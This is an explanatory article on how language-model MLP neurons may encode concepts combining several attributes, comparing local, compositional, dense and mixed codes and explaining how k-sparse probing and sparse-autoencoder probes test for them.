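# How neurons in language models encode concepts that combine several attributes

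## Attributes, combined concepts and the ways a layer could encode them

Language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In some models, they have found single numbers that track a simple property of a person named in the text, such as whether the person is a woman or is still alive. Such properties, which can vary independently of each other, are called attributes here. A conjunctive concept, such as "living woman" or "living female soccer player", holds only when several attributes all hold.

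A network that tracks gender with one number and life status with another could handle the concept of a living woman in several ways. It may have a third number for the combination. It may have only the two attribute numbers, which mark the combination when both are active. It may spread the combination across many numbers that also serve unrelated concepts, or it may not encode the combination at all. These options differ in how many numbers they use and in what the rest of the network can do with the result.

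### The MLP layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and are mainly responsible for extracting properties from the input.

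An MLP layer first multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned bias, which gives one sum per neuron. It then passes each sum separately through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$a = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

A second matrix turns the vector $a$ into the layer's output, which is added to the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of $a$. Gurnee and colleagues use the word only for these entries, not for entries of the residual stream or of the vectors inside attention layers. In the models they studied, $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. So a neuron acts roughly like a weighted sum with a cut-off, staying close to zero until the sum is high enough.

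The nonlinearity is the reason to look at neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by contrast with vectors that have no nonlinearity acting on them, such as those that represent words at a network's input. If we multiply all these word vectors by an invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read them, the network's output stays the same, but every entry of the vectors now holds a different mixture of the original entries. The individual entries are therefore no more likely to have a meaning than any other direction in the space. The same change doesn't generally preserve the output in an MLP layer, because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and mixing the entries before $\sigma$ is not the same as mixing them after. Researchers therefore call the neurons a privileged basis. There is some pressure during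 training to align useful properties with neurons, since two properties that share a neuron also share its cut-off and can interfere with each other.

A privileged basis encourages properties to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and Elhage and colleagues say that they often don't. There is some direct evidence that a privileged basis has this effect in language models. On a set of two-word phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found that the fifty most predictive neurons of a layer predicted better than the fifty most predictive entries of a randomly mixed copy of that layer.

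### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though the field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues use the term to mean an interpretable property that most people would recognise. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation. Under this assumption, when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In the special case where a feature's direction runs along one coordinate axis, a single neuron tracks that feature.

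A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The boundary depends on what counts as one feature. A neuron that fires for dice and for poetry is polysemantic, but one that fires for knives, forks and spoons could reasonably be called a cutlery neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons "faceted". Combined concepts raise the same difficulty. A neuron that fires only for living women is monosemantic if "living woman" is a feature, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that the line between one feature and a composition of related features is subtle.

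In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on the features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes this as a layer of dimension $n$ linearly representing many more than $n$ features. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This false signal is called interference.

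Superposition makes neurons polysemantic because there are fewer neurons than features, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways for a neuron to respond to unrelated things: features that are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons, features that the network represents nonlinearly, and compositional representation. Looking at one neuron can reveal polysemanticity, but establishing superposition requires finding more features than neurons.

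### The suggestion of 2023

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a combined concept might be a small group of attribute neurons when they discuss how to interpret their method. They trained linear probes on the activations of seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from a weighted sum of activations. Their k-sparse probes use at most k neurons.

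Sometimes a handful of neurons together predict a property well, but even the best single neuron predicts it badly. The property could be in superposition across polysemantic neurons, or it could be a union or intersection of simpler features that each have their own monosemantic neuron.

A union is fairly easy to tell apart from superposition. If "athlete" is really a union of neurons for particular sports, only one of those neurons fires for any given athlete, while neurons in superposition fire together. This test doesn't work for an intersection, because its neurons also fire together. For example, the paper reports single neurons that coded for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. It suggests that it is "likely more natural" for a model to represent the feature "living female soccer player" as "simply a composition of three different neuron aligned-features", namely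 living, female and plays soccer. According to the paper, a one-neuron probe for such a feature would have low accuracy, and a three-neuron probe would have high accuracy.

A small example illustrates the point about accuracy. Two genders, two life statuses and five sports make twenty groups of people, and each neuron is either on (1) or off (0). If the target is living female soccer players, the soccer neuron alone fires for four groups, three of them wrong, because it also fires for the dead women, living men and dead men who played. The neurons for female, living and soccer sum to 3 only for the target group, so a threshold of 2.5 separates it from all the others.

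The passage does not establish whether models do this. The gender and life-status neurons were findings, but the sentence about the soccer player was a conjecture used to illustrate an ambiguity in probing results. The passage reports no probe for the combined concept and does not justify the description "more natural".

The conjecture also assumes that all three neurons lie in the same layer, as the paper acknowledges. A model could have its "female" neuron in one layer and its "living" neuron several layers later. Both would write to the residual stream, and a still later layer could combine their outputs. A sparse probe that reads one layer at a time would miss the group. The paper says that models "almost certainly" compose features across layers, but leaves this for future work.

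### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Neuroscientists and builders of early neural networks had argued over the same choice for decades. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, began with the most straightforward scheme, a local representation, which uses one computing element for each entity. The equivalent in the brain is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the term began as a joke, and the best-known candidate, a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a sitcom.

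In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared four codes that on-off neurons could use to represent sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) examined what a neuron in the next layer could pick out from each of these codes. That neuron is a linear unit, which takes a weighted sum of the neurons before it and fires if the sum passes a threshold.

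Thorpe's "local" code has one neuron for every pair of colour and shape, such as a red triangle neuron and a red square neuron. It needs sixteen neurons, and one fires for each item. A later linear unit can select any set of items from this code by giving a weight of 1 to the neurons for those items and 0 to the others, with the threshold at one half. Olah's example is a unit that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without mixing up their colours and shapes.

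A local code may include several copies of each neuron. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* explains, citing Thorpe, that whether a code is local depends on how many different stimuli each neuron responds to, not on how many neurons respond to each stimulus. If a probe found three neurons for the soccer player, they might therefore be three copies of one dedicated neuron, in which case her representation would not be composed of separate attributes.

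The next code has one neuron per attribute value, four for colour and four for shape. Thorpe called it "semi-local", and Olah calls it compositional. It needs eight neurons, and two of them fire for each item. A later linear unit can select any colour or any shape. It can also select any single pair, with a weight of 1 on "green", a weight of 1 on "square" and a threshold of 1.5. The mixed set from the previous example is out of reach, and a short argument shows why. Write $w$ for the weights and $\theta$ for the threshold. To accept black circles and white triangles, the unit needs

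$$w_{black} + w_{circle} > \theta \quad\text{and}\quad w_{white} + w_{triangle} > \theta,$$

so the four weights together must exceed $2\theta$. To reject black triangles and white circles it needs

$$w_{black} + w_{triangle} \le \theta \quad\text{and}\quad w_{white} + w_{circle} \le \theta,$$

so the same four weights together must not exceed $2\theta$. No choice of weights does both.

This code is also ambiguous when it represents two objects at once. A red circle and a blue square activate the same four neurons as a red square and a blue circle. The problem is probably milder for people named in a text, since each token position has its own activations.

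The compositional code helps a network generalise. If a later unit has learned to react to "green", it also reacts to a green shape that was rare in training. Olah gives word embeddings as the classic case, in which Mikolov in 2013 found directions for properties such as gender and plural. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes something similar in an image network, where the vector for an elephant plus the vector for a pink ball comes close to the vector for a picture that contains both. This example combines two objects rather than two attributes of one object, so it is a looser parallel to the living woman than the word embeddings are.

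Four neurons can distinguish sixteen items, because four on/off values have $2^4 = 16$ patterns. Olah describes this dense code as maximal superposition. Its features are the colour-shape pairs, as in the local code, and it works only because no two of them occur together. A later linear unit can select any single item, since a flat boundary can cut one corner off a cube in four dimensions as in three. But if the patterns are assigned without regard to colour, the four red items sit at scattered corners, and in general no flat boundary separates them from the rest. A linear unit can select 1,882 of the 65,536 possible sets of items. The code also has no patterns left for in-between items, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

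Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code mixes the two strategies by using one shared set of neurons for colours and another for shapes. In Olah's reading, neurons A and B firing together mean "green", and D and E firing together mean "square". Three neurons are enough for each attribute. The four colours, for instance, could be AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each neuron then fires for three of the four colours, so none of them means green by itself, but a linear unit with weights of 1 on A, 1 on B and −1 on C can still select only green.

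The mixture can also use just two neurons for colour and two for shape. That makes four in all, as few as the dense code uses, so the number of neurons doesn't distinguish the two codes. They differ in whether colour and shape vary in separate groups of neurons. In this smaller mixture, a linear unit can still select any single colour or shape, but not every set of colours. For example, it cannot select the two colours that each turn on exactly one colour neuron while excluding the colours that turn on both or neither.

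The same counting works for the twenty groups of people. Using a dedicated neuron for each combination takes twenty neurons. Using one per attribute value takes nine: two for gender, two for life status and five for the sports. Seven are enough if a single "female" neuron and a single "living" neuron each indicate the opposite value when inactive. A dense code needs five, since $2^4 = 16$ is too few and $2^5 = 32$ is enough. A mixture can also use five: one for gender, one for life status and three shared by the sports.

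| Code | Neurons for 16 coloured shapes | Neurons for 20 groups of people | What a later linear unit can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per combination | 16 | 20 | Any set of combinations |
| One neuron per attribute value | 8 | 9 (or 7) | Any attribute value, any single combination, some sets |
| Dense | 4 | 5 | Any single combination; most attribute values and most sets are lost |
| Mixture | 4 or more | 5 or more | Any attribute value, any single combination, fewer sets than with one neuron per value |

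With numbers this small, a model has enough neurons to give every combination its own. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 524,000, so using twenty would make little difference. But each further yes-or-no attribute adds one neuron to the attribute code and doubles the number of combinations. Twenty such attributes have over a million combinations, about twice as many as the largest of these models has neurons, so most combinations cannot have a neuron of their own. A common or useful combination might well still have one. Trained toy networks support this possibility, as their most important features tend to get dedicated neurons and the less important ones share.

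### Why composition and superposition compete

Thorpe's codes are hard to place on a single scale from local to distributed. The neuroscientist Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, complained that the two terms describe neural codes poorly. One problem is that the same code can be local for one concept and distributed for another. *A theory of the brain* quotes a later criterion of Thorpe's, by which one can interpret the units of a local code directly, but those of a distributed code only with knowledge of the other units. By this test, the compositional code is local for "green" and distributed for "green square".

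Olah replaces the single scale with two separate strategies, composition and superposition. Composition represents an item by several independent features, while superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-authored, drew much the same distinction a year earlier. Olah's note adds the argument that both strategies use the same limited resource.

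A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can combine freely, they have $2^n$ combinations, each of which needs its own pattern, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If the features never combine, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can encode up to $2^m$ of them. Twenty neurons can therefore encode twenty freely combining attributes or about a million items that never occur together. People sometimes credit distributed representations with both broad generalisation and more features than neurons. On Olah's account, the first comes from composition and the second from superposition, and more of one tends to mean less of the other.

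The smallest example in Elhage and colleagues stores two features in a single number, with +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Either feature can be read when it is present alone. When both are present, they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present, so this code cannot represent their conjunction.

A layer can mix these strategies because real inputs rarely contain every combination of features. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. Suppose there are a hundred features, and at most two are ever present together. There are then 5,051 possible states: one with no features, 100 with a single feature and 4,950 with a pair. Thirteen on/off neurons have enough patterns to represent them all, but a hundred features that combined freely would need a hundred neurons. Olah describes this in terms of holes: combinations that rarely occur leave patterns free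 for other features to use.

A later layer can't necessarily read patterns just because they differ, so the figure of thirteen is only a lower bound. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, gives a more careful account. Recovering a vector of $n$ entries, at most $k$ of them nonzero, takes on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ measurements. Here the entries are features and the measurements are neurons, so for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that if each feature is present with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number present at once. The number of features that fit then grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, though by a larger factor when the features are sparser.

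Trained networks show the same dependence on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When every feature was always present, every neuron was monosemantic. As the features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared alongside monosemantic ones in the same network. When each feature was present one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

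Superposition depends as much on how often two features occur together as on how rare each one is. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In one, a feature is absent, but another feature that shares its neurons makes it look present. In the other, both features are present and the network has to represent each at its proper strength, which is much harder with the nonlinearities that transformers use. Toy networks therefore tend to superpose features that never appear together rather than features that often do.

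This reasoning gives a rough prediction for people. "Female" and "living" are both present at every mention of a living woman, so they should be encoded with little interference between them. Few people are known for two sports, so sports could share neurons. The result would look like Thorpe's mixture, which lends the 2023 conjecture some support. That support is limited because keeping two attributes apart requires separate directions, which need not be single neurons. There could also be a neuron for the combination in addition to the attribute neurons. Combinations can share neurons too. In a construction by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), one layer computes the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

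### What a probe for "red" finds

Olah uses the coloured shapes to warn about relying on probes to tell these codes apart. In the local code, the layer has only neurons for colour-shape pairs. A linear probe for "red" would still succeed completely on this layer, by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, but Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that the layer has a "red" feature.

The next layer can compute the same sum as the probe, so "red" is available to the rest of the network either way. The disagreement is therefore about the parts from which the layer builds its code, not about the information in it. The parts still matter because, with pair neurons, a later unit can respond to red circles and red squares in unrelated ways, and training on one need not carry over to the other. In a compositional code, both activate the same "red" neuron, which links the unit's responses to them.

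A probe for "living female soccer player" also succeeds on a layer that has neurons for the attributes but none for the combination, as in the example with the threshold of 2.5. An unrestricted probe can therefore succeed for an attribute or a combination, whichever of the two the layer has neurons for.

Limiting the number of neurons a probe can use makes the two encodings partly distinguishable again. If each of the twenty groups has its own neuron, a probe needs one neuron for the living female soccer player and ten for "female". If each attribute has its own neuron, it needs three for the soccer player and one for "female". But these counts are ambiguous when neurons are polysemantic. A probe could need three neurons for the soccer player because each encodes one of her attributes, or because each responds to living female soccer players and to many unrelated things.

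## How k-sparse probing finds small groups of neurons

k-sparse probing measures how many neurons a probe needs to detect a concept such as "living female soccer player". For each concept and layer, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the k neurons that best predict the concept and recorded how well they do. Plotting the score against k gives a curve whose shape depends partly on how the layer encodes the concept.

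### From labelled tokens to a score

The method starts from texts in which some tokens are labeled positive if the concept holds and negative if it doesn't. The choice of negatives limits what a probe can show. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general predicts "politician" nearly as well as a neuron for politicians, because few random tokens concern people. If all the examples are names of people, a neuron for politicians looks the same as one for anything political. For the concept of a living female soccer player, the most informative negatives differ in only one attribute: dead female players, living male players, and living women who did something else.

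The researcher then runs the model on the texts and records one MLP layer's activations at the labelled tokens in a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. In the largest Pythia model of the 2023 study, each layer has 16,384 neurons. Some labels, such as language, apply to a whole passage, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. Averaging loses detail, since a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs would both appear to respond to French in general.

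Next, a selection method picks k columns, and the researcher fits a logistic regression to those columns alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_k a_k)}}$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and fitting the probe sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe labels a token positive if $p$ is above a cut-off, usually one half, which happens exactly when a weighted sum of the $k$ activations passes a threshold.

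The last step is a test on tokens that the probe did not see in training. Each prediction is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) or a true negative. Precision is the share of the probe's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

F1 combines the two and stays low if either of them is low:

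$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy is less useful for rare concepts. If one person in eight is a target, a probe that labels everyone a non-target is right 87.5% of the time, even though its recall is zero. The researcher repeats the procedure for every layer and for a range of values of k.

### Choosing the k neurons

A layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 730 billion sets of three neurons and about $10^{29}$ sets of eight. Finding the most predictive set is an NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Most methods therefore score each neuron and keep the k neurons with the highest scores.

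The simplest score is the mean difference. For neuron $j$, it is the average activation over the positive tokens $P$ minus the average over the negative tokens $N$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect relations that the mean misses, such as a neuron that takes intermediate values on positives and extreme values on negatives. L1 ranking trains a probe on all the candidate neurons with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero, then ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. Before the 2023 study, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) had already proposed a supervised search for single neurons and groups of neurons tied to a property.

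Scoring neurons one by one can select redundant neurons for a combined concept. Suppose a layer has three nearly identical "female" neurons, each with a larger mean difference than the "living" and "soccer" neurons. The top three neurons are then all "female" neurons, and a probe on them does hardly better than a probe on one. A method that evaluates neurons together can avoid this redundancy.

Gurnee and colleagues added two methods for choosing the neurons. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats until one neuron is left. This gives probes for many values of k in a single pass. In their study of model size, they started with 256 neurons. Optimal sparse probing searches for the set of k neurons with the lowest training loss and can prove that no other set does better. It uses a cutting-plane algorithm,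 which keeps raising a lower bound on the loss until the bound meets the loss of the best set found so far.

This guarantee is much weaker in practice. To save computing time, the researchers kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference, and only 50 for optimal sparse probing. Fifty neurons form 19,600 possible sets of three, so the proof covers a tiny part of the original search. The algorithm also had a 60-second limit, which it often reached at larger k. The result is also optimal only for a given strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which often had to be fairly high to speed up the search.

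The filter could also remove a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. For example, one neuron might fire for the target and for mentions of dice, while another fires only for dice. If dice are rare in the dataset, the second neuron would have almost no mean difference, but subtracting its activation from the first neuron's would leave a signal for the target alone.

The 2023 study compared the methods and found these F1 scores on held-out data. Each score is an average over features and models, using the best layer for each feature and model.

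| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

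The comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding, and the choice among the other methods matters little. Mean difference is about 180 times as fast as optimal sparse probing, and its F1 is about one point lower at k = 3 and k = 8. L1 ranking scores higher than optimal sparse probing from k = 6 on. This is possible because of the filter and the time limit, and because the lowest training loss need not give the highest F1 on new data. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast method to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal one to improve and verify the choice.

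Random neurons do surprisingly well, with an F1 of 0.573 for one neuron and 0.755 for eight. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that even random neurons contain substantial information about the labels. The set-up may explain part of these scores. The random neurons probably came from the 1,024 with the largest mean difference, since the paper describes that filter as applying to all experiments. Each score is also the best of as many as 32 layers. Either way, an F1 of 0.75 with eight neurons is weak evidence that those neurons have a special connection to a concept.

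### The curve for a conjunction and the curve for a union

The average scores rise slowly with k, but an average over more than a hundred features does not show the individual curves. An idealised example shows what the curve for a conjunction would look like. In this example, three independent attributes are each true of half of all people, and each has a neuron that is on exactly when the attribute holds. Of 800 people, the 100 with all three attributes are the targets.

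With k = 1, the best the probe can do is to accept everyone who turns on one of the neurons. That is 400 people, including all 100 targets, so recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. Two of the neurons are on together for 200 people, which raises precision to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67. All three are on together only for the targets, and F1 is 1.00. In general, for $m$ such attributes and a probe on $k$ of their neurons,

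$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1 + 2^{\,m-k}}.$$

A perfect dedicated neuron for the combination would score 1.00 at k = 1, and further neurons could add nothing.

The one-neuron score of 0.40 depends on how the researcher trains the probe. Only a quarter of the people who activate the neuron are targets, so an ordinary logistic regression with a cutoff of 0.5 would classify everyone as a non-target and score zero. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by giving the positive and negative classes equal total weight in training.

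A union has a different curve. Suppose that a layer has no "athlete" neuron but has five sport neurons, each of which fires for a different fifth of the athletes and for nobody else. A probe that uses one of these neurons has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. With two, three, four and five neurons, F1 is 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and 1.00. In general, a probe that uses $k$ of $m$ such neurons, each covering an equal share, has an F1 of $2k/(m+k)$. These values assume that athletes make up no more than a fifth of the dataset, since otherwise a probe could beat 0.33 by labeling everyone an athlete. In the 2023 study's occupation data, about 17% of the examples were positive, so labeling everyone an athlete would score 0.29.

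The make-up of the dataset can greatly change these curves. Suppose the researcher builds a balanced dataset for the conjunction, with 700 targets and 100 people from each of the seven other groups. One attribute neuron is now on for the 700 targets and only 300 others, so precision is 0.70 and F1 is 0.82. F1 rises to 0.93 with two neurons and 1.00 with three, whereas the same neurons gave 0.40, 0.67 and 1.00 before. If the neurons were somewhat noisy, the researcher could easily mistake the new curve for that of an imperfect dedicated neuron.

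Correlated attributes also flatten the curve. If nearly all the female soccer players in a dataset are alive, neurons for "female" and "soccer" are enough to separate living female soccer players from almost everyone else, and a third neuron for "living" adds almost nothing. A two-neuron result would not show that the model does not encode whether someone is alive. To test for all three attributes, the dataset needs enough people in each of the eight combinations of these attributes.

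### What precision, recall and co-activation can separate

The curves of the union and the conjunction both start low and climb to 1.00, but single neurons make different errors in the two cases. A neuron from the conjunction fires for every target but also for many other people, so it has high recall and low precision. A neuron from the union fires only for athletes but misses most of them, so it has high precision and low recall.

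Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall to judge whether a neuron is broader or narrower than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on all the passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A probe for verbs found a neuron with high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or plural main verbs. The second neuron responds to something like "verb, but not passive", so a single neuron can respond to a category that takes several grammatical terms to describe. This doesn't show that models also have such neurons for combinations of facts about people.

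Precision and recall can't distinguish a conjunction from superposition. Three polysemantic neurons could produce the same counts as the three attribute neurons. Each would fire for all 100 targets and for 300 other inputs that are unrelated to one another. Any two would share 100 of those other inputs, and only the targets would activate all three. Precision, recall and F1 would then be the same as before at every k. Gurnee and colleagues note that low precision with high recall is also consistent with superposition, and that all their neurons for word pairs such as "social security" had higher recall than precision.

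Counting how many of the chosen neurons fire together on each positive example (their co-activation) identifies the union, as explained earlier, but does not distinguish the conjunction from superposition.

| What the layer has | F1 at k = 1, 2, 3 | Precision and recall at k = 1 | Neurons on for each positive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | The one neuron |
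| Three attribute neurons, all required | 0.40, 0.67, 1.00 | 0.25 and 1.00 | All three |
| Five sport neurons, any one enough | 0.33, 0.57, 0.75 | 1.00 and 0.20 | One of five |
| Three polysemantic neurons | 0.40, 0.67, 1.00 | 0.25 and 1.00 | All three |

To tell a "female" neuron from a polysemantic one, researchers have to look at the false positives. Those of a "female" neuron are all women, whereas those of a polysemantic neuron have no common property. This check requires text well beyond the probing dataset, because researchers can't learn from a dataset of only people's names that a neuron also fires for dice. Someone must also judge what counts as a common property.

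A probing dataset can make a neuron look more specific than it is. One neuron in the 2023 study had an F1 score above 0.95 for tokens in the titles of arXiv papers, with random other tokens as the main negatives. But paper titles accounted for less than half of all its activations. The rest were on section titles, so "title" describes the neuron better than "paper title". Section titles are too rare among random tokens to have lowered the F1 score much.

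### Errors that come from the probe

A probe can score well with k neurons because the neurons were well chosen or because the classifier is good. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that earlier studies had mixed up these two explanations. They studied the 768 entries of the word vectors in multilingual BERT, an older language model, rather than MLP neurons. Their 156 test cases combined nine languages, three layers, and grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. They tested two kinds of classifier with three rankings of the entries, the same rankings reversed, and a random order.

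In almost half of the cases, every proper ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as hoped. In the others, one classifier using a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other classifier using its own best ranking. One of the two classifiers was especially good at memorising each word's label, which raised its accuracy regardless of which entries it received. The 2023 study avoids part of this problem by training the same kind of classifier, a logistic regression, after every selection method, so the differences it finds between methods come from the choice of neurons.

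Probes in general risk memorising labels, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model's knowledge of language can't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

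On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to control tasks because they treat a word like "love" as always a noun or always a verb, which is unlike real language and rewards pure memorisation. Selectivity is still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) teaches it.

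A k-sparse probe has only k weights and a constant, so it has little room to memorise its training data, which Gurnee and colleagues count among its advantages. Choosing the neurons adds a little flexibility. The choice of one set of three from 730 billion can store at most about 39 bits, or the answers to 39 yes-or-no questions. That could matter with a few dozen training examples but hardly with thousands.

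Small k brings a different problem, because the probe leaves out neurons that add nothing to its predictions. Suppose a layer has a perfect dedicated neuron for living female soccer players as well as the three attribute neurons. A one-neuron probe finds the dedicated neuron and scores 1.00, but doesn't reveal the other three. So a perfect score at k = 1 doesn't show that the model lacks a compositional code for the same people. Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning, removing the neurons found so far and probing again. In this example, the second round would produce the curve of the conjunction.

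A layer can contain information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov tested for this by shifting the top-ranked entries from their average value for one label towards their average for another, and checking whether the model's output changed as intended, for instance from "makes" to "made". The ranking that had done best in probing with small sets of entries was generally not the best for changing the output. Ranking by mean difference most often had the largest intended effect, although it had usually done worse in probing. This gives some support to the mean-difference filter used in the 2023 study, but probing alone can't establish that the model uses the neurons it finds.

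### Sparse probes since 2023

Most later work has applied the method to the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction has a latent, a number that gives its strength and is usually zero. If latents match human concepts better than neurons do, a probe on a few latents should work especially well.

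In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with topics ranging from an athlete's sport to whether a headline made the front page. Their main experiments used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They selected 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, they trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, directly on the model's activations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

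The researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods improves results, using a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. This is fairer than comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with a single baseline, since one of the probes might win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding the probes didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, the probes also did worse than logistic regression when the training labels contained errors, and often when the test examples differed in kind from the training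 examples.

In one of these failures, a latent was narrower than its label. The researchers trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" and tested it on French translations. The probe's best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English examples and 0.64 on the French ones, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It tracked something closer to "living room, in English" than to the idea of a living room. An English-only dataset couldn't have revealed this, just as a dataset of living people couldn't reveal whether a "female" neuron responds only when the person is alive.

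Some single latents also predicted labels for the wrong reasons. The best latent for headlines from the Obama years had an AUC of 0.78 but appeared to respond to strings of numbers. Another latent separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by firing on punctuation. This worked because the ChatGPT examples in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. The best latent for male historical figures responded to references to women. With a negative weight, such a latent can detect men well, so a probe's label may not match what its unit responds to.

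These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders for prediction. They don't settle how a model encodes a concept, since an ordinary probe may do better by combining many weak clues. But they show that a probe on a few units should be compared with a strong baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It fits probes with 1, 20 and 100 latents and compares the 20-latent probes with probes on 20 random active latents. It also repeats the selection of latents within each part of the training data, so that validation examples can't influence the choice.

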